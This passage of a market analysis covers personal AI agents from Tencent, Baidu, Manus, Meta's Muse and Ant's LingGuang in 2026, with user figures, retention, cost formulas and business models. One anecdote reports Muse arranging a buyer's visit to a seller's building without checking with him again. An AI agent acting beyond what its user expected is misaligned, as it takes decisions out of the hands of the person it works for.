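LightVela, which Tencent's cloud business launched at the end of September, has nearly the opposite strengths. It gives an agent a place to run continuously but doesn't come with WeChat's social features and services. The team traces it to the OpenClaw installation events in March, after which people still needed a stable place to run their agents. In early November, LightVela was still a trial for developers.

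Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, is also getting an agent. IT之家's *消息称腾讯将推出“元宝助手”App，布局Personal Agent赛道* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that the Yuanbao team was building a separate app with long-term memory, called Yuanbao Assistant. On 28 November, a blogger on 凤凰网 wrote in *豆包小豆还热乎，元宝“小元”又来了* (2026) that Yuanbao was recruiting the first testers for an assistant called Xiaoyuan. The evidence is screenshots that users posted. Applicants had to fill in a questionnaire and were not guaranteed a place. Xiaoyuan is probably Yuanbao Assistant under a new name.

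钛媒体's *Muse发布一个月，Personal Agent让新 BAT 集体上头* (2026) mentions another Tencent project, Handy Bot, which the company reportedly planned to release as a separate app. How it relates to Tencent's other projects is unclear.

Despite these projects, Tencent's priority is WorkBuddy, its agent for office work. In August, management said it was directing resources to WorkBuddy first and had lowered the priority of other AI products. WorkBuddy has more than 10 million daily users, and its third-quarter revenue was over five times that of the second quarter, according to *腾讯AI内部赛马，元宝为何输？* (竞合人工智能, 2026). Because WorkBuddy already earns money from companies, Tencent can more easily justify giving computing power to it than to a product that reminds people about vouchers.

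### Baidu

In January 2026, Baidu moved its document library and file-storage service out of its mobile business and combined them in a new business group, the Personal Super Intelligence Group (PSIG). The group's head, Wang Ying, reports directly to Baidu's founder, Robin Li.

The group's main agent is Kuku AI, which Baidu launched as GenFlow in April 2025 and renamed on 14 August 2026. Wang told 智东西 that the name comes from *kuku*, which suggests getting on with a job (*刚刚！百度甩出AI办公大招，库库AI双端上线，月活超2500万*, 2026). Kuku AI has its own desktop app, website and WeChat-style mini-program, and requires no invitation.

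Kuku AI mostly produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations, drawing on Baidu's library and on files that users let it read. It also has some of the abilities of a personal agent. Baidu promises long-term memory and tasks that run around the clock in publicity that 财经网 carried as *AI办公赛道行业第一，GenFlow AI办公MAU超2500万* (2026). A user could, for example, have it watch a share price and send a message when a condition is met, even with their computer switched off. This resembles LingGuang's hourly gold-price check, but there is little sign that Kuku AI will manage family or household affairs.

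Baidu reported 25 million monthly users of Kuku AI's office functions in August and more than 40 million in September. 网易智能's *百度：库库AI全球AI办公月活超4000万 海外版Kooko用户破千万* (2026) states that the September figure is worldwide. The August figure may not have included users abroad, so actual growth over the five weeks was probably less than 60%.

Baidu has two other agents, the general-purpose 心响 (April 2025) and the office agent DuMate (March 2026). AI故事计划 considers none of the three a household name.

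### Manus and other start-ups

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, released a personal agent called Cue on 28 September. Each Cue agent has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. It can email a supplier from its own address instead of the user's, wait for a reply and pay within a budget the user has set. Businesses still have to accept that the agent acts for a real customer.

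Manus announced at the end of 2025 that it was joining Meta, then became independent again on 1 September 2026, one week before Meta launched Muse. On 8 October its parent company, Butterfly Effect, announced more than $500 million in new funding. 钛媒体 reports that the investors include Tencent, whose own agents compete with Manus.

On 24 September, a smaller Chinese start-up led by Qi Junyuan released a personal agent, Today, in China. Outside China, OpenAI has built its Dots agents into ChatGPT, Anthropic has released Claude Duet, and the start-up Instinct has raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion.

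### Are the largest companies racing or holding back?

Some Chinese media describe the field as a race. 财经网 wrote in early November that competition was heating up, and the announcements support this. Between 24 September and 28 November, Today, Cue, LightVela, Qwen Go!, LingGuang 2.0 and Xiaodou all appeared, and Yuanbao began looking for testers. Manus's funding suggests that investors also expect personal agents to matter.

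Others think the three largest companies, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, are holding back. The technology outlet 字母榜 argued this on 24 November in *大厂Personal Agent，到底来不来？* (2026), and AI故事计划 made a similar argument on 5 November. One reason they give is that existing chatbots are gaining many of the same abilities. Qwen can already order takeaways and book flights, and Doubao has tested paying water, electricity and gas bills. These companies can add agent functions to an app people already have, without persuading them to install another.

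Cost is another reason, since every user needs tokens and usually a cloud computer. Research firm QuestMobile put Doubao's monthly users at 419 million in September. If ByteDance offered Xiaodou to just 1% of them, it would need cloud computers for about 4.2 million people, though not all of the computers would be busy at once.

字母榜 adds that these companies make money from the time people spend in their apps, which falls when an agent saves them time. For example, Doubao once showed products from several shopping platforms but now offers only those sold through Douyin.

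ByteDance opened Xiaodou's test on the morning of 24 November, and 第一财经 reported it at 11:50. At 17:12 that day, DoNews republished a 字母榜 article that said Xiaodou had yet to appear and ByteDance probably wouldn't make its own Muse.

字母榜's prediction was wrong, but ByteDance's test fits the rest of the argument fairly well. ByteDance called the product exploratory, limited it to invited users and planned to move its abilities into Doubao. Alibaba and Tencent were also restricting access to their agents. The companies are clearly competing to build personal agents, but the largest three aren't yet seeking a mass audience.

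This doesn't prove they lack interest. A mistake in WeChat could affect far more people than a mistake in a new app, which is a good reason to test slowly. 程 summarises another explanation from the investment bank CICC, which is that large companies start with their own services because permission to use other companies' apps is hard to get and running the models is expensive.

Evidence is mixed that companies without a leading chatbot are more eager to release personal agents. Ant fits the claim, having opened LingGuang 2.0 to everyone seven weeks after Muse appeared. Baidu fits it less well, because although Kuku AI is open to everyone, Baidu launched it long before Muse and aims it at office workers. There is no sign that Baidu has rushed out a general personal agent since September.

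Tencent also fits this pattern only partly. Yuanbao had only 37 million monthly users in September, down from 114 million during a costly Chinese New Year promotion and less than a quarter of Qwen's 158 million, so by this logic Tencent should be one of the most eager companies. It does have the most projects, but it has put WorkBuddy first, and it can still reach people through WeChat if Yuanbao fails.

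AI故事计划 also describes a graduate who applied for a strategy job at a company that dominates local services, a description that fits Meituan. Both interviews included questions about personal agents, and one interviewer asked whether WeChat would build one. The questions suggest that the company was worried, but this is one applicant's experience, and a strategy team would probably ask about any fashionable product.

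### LingGuang's place in the group

In early December, LingGuang 2.0 appears to have been the only personal agent for everyday life from a large Chinese company that anyone could use without an invitation. Xiaodou is its closest rival in design, since both are separate apps that monitor a user's affairs and make suggestions. Qwen Go! has more impressive published examples of dealing with a company on the user's behalf.

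Ant has a head start because LingGuang is open to everyone. Ant can see which tasks people hand over and where the agent fails, while ByteDance learns from a smaller, invited group. But Ant could lose this lead quickly. LingGuang had 20 million users in total by 5 November, including people who tried the first version and left, while Doubao has about twenty times as many in a single month. If ByteDance adds Xiaodou's best functions to Doubao, most of those people will get a personal agent without having to look for one.

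### Why Ant and Alibaba have separate agents

Alibaba and Ant run separate agents, Qwen and LingGuang, although Alibaba's shopping business and Ant's payment records would seem to make them natural partners. Neither company is known to have publicly explained why, but ownership is part of the reason. Alibaba owns only about a third of Ant, so it gets all of the profit from Qwen but only about a third of the value of any profit from LingGuang.

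The companies also ended their data-sharing agreement in 2022, so a joint agent would need new agreements between them, as well as the user's authorisation, to combine Taobao orders with Alipay bills.

Ant also has a commercial reason not to rely on Qwen, which already connects to Alipay, Taobao, Gaode and the travel service Fliggy. Ant would still process the payments, but Alibaba would influence where people shopped. 程 quotes an unnamed product manager at a large technology company who described the general fear that apps will become mere back ends if they all give their permissions to one assistant. The manager said no company will accept that.

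The separation is inconvenient for users. LingGuang can see from a user's Alipay bills that they bought a frying pan, but it probably couldn't claim the 52-yuan refund because it has trouble with Taobao. Qwen Go! can claim it, if Alibaba has accepted the user's application.

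## Do people keep using personal agents, and what do they cost to run?

About a quarter of the people who had set up Muse were using it on any given day in October 2026. This is a good result for a new app, but Muse was only six weeks old. Ant has published no comparable figure for LingGuang 2.0. Neither company has shown that its agent earns enough to cover its costs.

### How many people use Muse?

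When Meta announced its third-quarter results on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). According to a partly AI-translated transcript in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), about 25% of them used Muse on any given day, which would be roughly 2.5 million people.

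Sensor Tower, which estimates app use from outside, put Muse's daily users at 2.5 million on 16 October, 15% more than a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Meta's own 25% implies the same number for 10 million accounts. The match is partly luck, because Sensor Tower estimates use of the app, while people can also reach Muse through its website and WhatsApp. 字母榜 puts the number at nearly 2.9 million for late October.

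| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Over 5 million | Downloads |
| 1 October | 3 million | People who used Muse in a week |
| 16 October | 2.5 million | People who used the app that day (estimate) |
| 21 October | 10.9 million, including 10.2 million in the US | Downloads (estimate) |
| 21 October | Over 10 million | Accounts set up in the US and Canada |
| Late October | Nearly 2.9 million | People who used Muse in a day |
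| 9 November | Over 11 million | Users in the US and Canada |

The figures for 1 October come from *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026). Weekly use may be a better measure for a personal agent than daily use, since someone whose agent is tracking an air fare has no reason to open the app every day.

The downloads partly reflect Meta's marketing. Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) reports that only 11 other apps, most of them games, had reached 10 million US downloads so quickly. One that wasn't a game was Threads, Meta's social network, which Meta could also promote on Facebook and Instagram. Sensor Tower estimated that Meta spent 39% of its advertising budget on Muse in October, up from 23% in September.

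### Do they come back?

Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of Muse's US users came back seven days after installing it and 23% came back after 14 days. Average retention for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok was 19% after seven days and 16% after 14.

Some Chinese coverage, including a column that DoNews republished, lists these rates right after Meta's 25%, as though Meta had announced them too. On the call, Meta said only that Muse's retention was more than twice that of Threads in its early days and higher than other AI apps had at the start.

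Muse's lead over its rivals shrank in the second week. Its retention fell from 30% on day 7 to 23%, a loss of almost a quarter of its remaining users, while its rivals' retention fell from 19% to 16%, a loss of about a sixth. Two measurements are too few to show where retention will level off. The groups also differ, because people who install a new agent in its first weeks tend to be curious about AI, while many who installed ChatGPT in 2026 had probably put it off for years.

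Zuckerberg also said that the longer early users had been using Muse, the more likely they were to keep using it. This would be true of almost any app, because the people who dislike it leave first.

广琳, a Chinese student in the United States, told AI故事计划 that she stopped using Muse after trying it a few times. She signed up in a few minutes and found the email reminders useful, but she already relied on Claude for most of her studies and internship work. If she kept her account, she is presumably still counted among the 10 million.

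Active users aren't necessarily satisfied either. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, let Muse answer his Facebook Marketplace messages, and it arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard. Robb had expected Muse to ask him again before anyone came to his building. Meta found no breach of its privacy controls, and Robb would still be counted as an active user that day.

Growth seems to have slowed sharply after the earnings call. Muse gained an average of about 230,000 accounts a day up to 21 October. If the 11 million that Ingham reported on 9 November was up to date, it then gained about 50,000 a day. Both totals are rounded, but even an increase from 10.0 to 11.9 million would mean the daily rate had more than halved. 字母榜 had already suspected a slowdown on much weaker evidence, namely that nobody published new figures for over two weeks after 20 October.

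Everyone who tries Muse counts as active on their first day, so fewer newcomers also means fewer daily users. At 230,000 a day, newcomers would make up about 9% of the 2.5 million daily users. The daily total could therefore fall by nearly 200,000 without any existing user losing interest.

### What people buy through Muse

Meta says shopping is the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of users do something related to shopping, and the average order is over $200. 程 reports that more than a quarter had completed an order in the chat, but the transcript's broader wording could include people who only compared prices.

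The average includes travel, which makes it harder to interpret. For example, nine grocery orders of $60 and one $1,500 flight would average $204. Meta didn't give the number of orders, so the total value of purchases is unknown.

Early demand for Muse seems to have been larger than the companies expected. Zuckerberg said that Plaid, which connects apps to people's bank accounts, had never seen so much traffic from a connector. Meta also had to arrange a higher credit limit with Stripe in the first week. Muse may have caused much of Stripe's 38-fold rise in agents' purchases, if that figure covers the month Muse launched. 财经网 warns against applying the figure to payments worldwide, because it covers one channel for one month.

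字母榜 cites an independent American researcher who found that the most common use was instead chores involving money, such as negotiating bills, changing insurance and claiming refunds, at 19.6% of uses. The researcher may have categorized shopping differently or studied a different group of users.

### What LingGuang's figures count

Ant's figures mostly count tasks rather than users. LingGuang 2.0 took on 1.16 million tasks in its first week, with about three runs each, and the total had passed 3 million by 11 November.

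That suggests growing use. If the first count ended on 3 November, users added about 166,000 matters a day in the first week and 230,000 a day over the next eight days. But those eight days led up to Singles' Day, when many people want to watch prices. A figure for late November would show much better whether users still found things for LingGuang to do after the sales, but none is known.

The number of users could be almost anything below these totals. If each person had set up three matters, 1.16 million matters would mean about 390,000 users. The number would be smaller still if a few enthusiasts had set up dozens each.

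Runs are a poor measure of interest because they happen without the user. Suppose somebody asks LingGuang to check the price of a perfume every two hours, then buys the perfume in a shop and forgets about the task. LingGuang could still add 12 runs a day until the task is closed, even though that person would no longer be included in a count of daily users from the first day they didn't use it.

The totals also don't show whether the tasks succeeded. A run that finds a cheaper flight and a run that can't load the airline's page may count equally. Ant would have to publish how many tasks met the user's goal, how many stopped early and how many alerts users acted on for readers to judge success.

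Ant's total of 20 million users doesn't measure how many people keep using LingGuang as an agent, because many of them may have come for the first version's flash apps and never seen version 2.0.

### What an agent costs to run

A personal agent's two main costs are tokens and a cloud computer, and it can run up both while its owner is asleep. A simple formula for the monthly cost of one user is:

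monthly cost = (runs × tokens per run × price per token) + (machine hours × price per hour)

Neither Ant nor Meta publishes these costs, so this example uses assumed values. A user has five ongoing tasks. Each run takes five minutes and uses 20,000 tokens, the model costs 2 yuan per million tokens, and the machine costs 0.3 yuan an hour.

| Five tasks, over 30 days | Machine on only during runs | Machine always on |
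|---|---|---|
| Each checked once a day | About 10 yuan | 222 yuan |
| Each checked every hour | 234 yuan | 360 yuan |

With daily checks, the tokens cost only 6 yuan, and nearly all of the 222 yuan pays for a machine that sits idle. A company can avoid most of the idle cost by saving the user's files, switching the machine off and giving the hardware to someone else until the next run. With hourly checks and a machine that switches off between runs, the model is the larger expense, at 144 of the 234 yuan.

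The 6 yuan estimate may be too low. The blogger who complained about OpenClaw's expense paid 30 to 80 yuan a month for tokens, even with very light use. Long browser jobs can also take far more than 20,000 tokens, because the model processes each new page along with much of what came before.

A Muse subscriber who used the full allowance of the $20 monthly plan, 500 million tokens a week, would pay less than one cent per million tokens. At the 2 yuan per million tokens assumed above, that usage would cost Meta about $600 a month. Meta must have much lower costs, or expect most subscribers to use only a small part of their allowance. Both are probably true, since companies pay much less to process text that the model has already processed.

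Zuckerberg acknowledged that Muse uses a lot of computing power, and said he expected it to become more than ten times as efficient within a year. The total cost might not fall as much. In the example with hourly checks, making the model ten times cheaper would cut the bill from 234 yuan to about 104, because the machine would still cost 90. People might also give the agent more to do, which would offset some of the savings.

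### Who could pay for it?

Even the lowest cost in the table, 10 yuan per user per month, is hard to cover if the product is free. The companies can charge users, take a share of what users buy, or use the agent to support an existing business. The percentages below are also assumptions.

| Source of income | Assumption | Needed to cover 10 yuan per user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 5% of users pay | 200 yuan a month from each subscriber |
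| Share of purchases | The shop pays a 2% fee | 500 yuan of purchases a month per user |
| Existing payment business | Ant keeps 0.5% of each payment | 2,000 yuan a month per user in payments that Alipay would otherwise have missed |

Subscriptions work best for people who use an agent heavily and can afford it. OpenAI offers dots to subscribers paying at least $100 a month, according to 程, which is more than most households can afford. CICC expects high computing costs to make it hard for separate paid plans to succeed quickly. Subscribers are likely to be heavy users, so each one may cost much more than 10 yuan to serve.

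Meta plans to charge merchants a fee on purchases. If the fee were 2%, Meta would earn $4 on a $200 order and need 50 such orders to make $200. Zuckerberg said Meta already earns hundreds of dollars a year from the average US user and expects to earn more from Muse users in the long term. That forecast covers all of Meta's apps, so the fees wouldn't have to provide the whole amount. He also said users could connect Muse to Meta's other products to make content and advertising more personal, which would bring in money from the existing business too.

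Commission suits LingGuang less well, because its best results in reviews came from finding forgotten subscriptions and waiting for lower prices. Cancelling a cloud-storage plan saves the user money but earns Ant no commission, and a cheaper pair of headphones earns it a smaller one. Ant would also need an agreement with JD to be paid when LingGuang recommends a phone sold there.

Reaching such agreements is the main obstacle, according to the column that DoNews republished. Companies pay for office AI by the seat or by the token, but a purchase made by a personal agent also depends on other companies' goods, deliveries and customer relationships. Personal agents do not yet have an arrangement like the one the column describes for Android. Google gave Android to phone makers for free, with agreements on app distribution and shared income that let everyone involved make money.

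Shopping sites also have advertising income to protect. Amazon's was about $68.6 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to 程. A merchant might gladly pay an agent 2% if it no longer had to buy adverts, but Amazon would have reason to refuse the agent because it would lose that income.

Supporting an existing business is probably the easiest option for Ant. LingGuang wouldn't have to make a profit if it persuaded enough people to use Alipay instead of WeChat's payment service. But only additional payments would count, so Ant gains very little if LingGuang reminds someone to pay an electricity bill that they always pay through Alipay anyway. Ant has less to lose than ByteDance when an agent saves people time, because a payment company depends less on keeping them on the screen.

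### Doubts about demand, and reasons to wait

蔡欣琦, co-founder of an AI start-up, told AI故事计划 that people may want a personal agent but won't pay for one. Proactive agents were fashionable among investors in the first half of 2026, and her company built one. By July or August it was shifting to business customers, because finding users cost too much and ordinary people needed the product less than the team had expected. The heaviest users were people who handle a lot of information, such as chief executives, and there weren't enough of them.

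This is one company's experience, from before Muse came out. Meta can advertise to the 3.6 billion daily users of its apps, which makes customers much easier to find but doesn't get them to pay. Its decision to charge merchants suggests that it largely agrees with 蔡欣琦 on this.

字母榜 argues that demand is also weaker in China because many of the chores that impressed Muse's American users, such as cancelling subscriptions and claiming refunds, are already easy there. Chinese apps offer one-tap cancellation and automatic refunds when prices fall. The argument is reasonable for people who know what to cancel or how to claim a refund, but an agent can still help those who don't. LingGuang's reviewers found subscriptions they had forgotten about, and Qwen Go! recovered 52 yuan for someone who didn't know how to claim it.

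字母榜 recommends that the largest Chinese companies wait until models improve, other companies open their apps and the costs make sense. It doesn't consider the technology very hard to build, so a company could enter later without falling far behind. But users may not want to switch by then, because an agent that has spent a year learning someone's budget, family and travel habits is more useful to that person than a new one with slightly better software.

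Zuckerberg has a different reason to expand before Muse makes money. He wants billions of people to have agents that can work with each other and with businesses, and such a network becomes more useful as it grows. He expects Muse to be highly profitable within years if computing keeps getting more efficient. According to 东方财富网's summary of the call, Meta's AI business will start to bring in additional income in 2027 at the earliest, and large-scale commercial success will take longer.

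Meta can afford to wait for a return on its agent, though not easily. Advertising provided $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, but its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was minus $2.1 billion. It expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. Ant also has a large business that could support LingGuang, but it hasn't said how much it is prepared to spend on the agent or when it expects a return.
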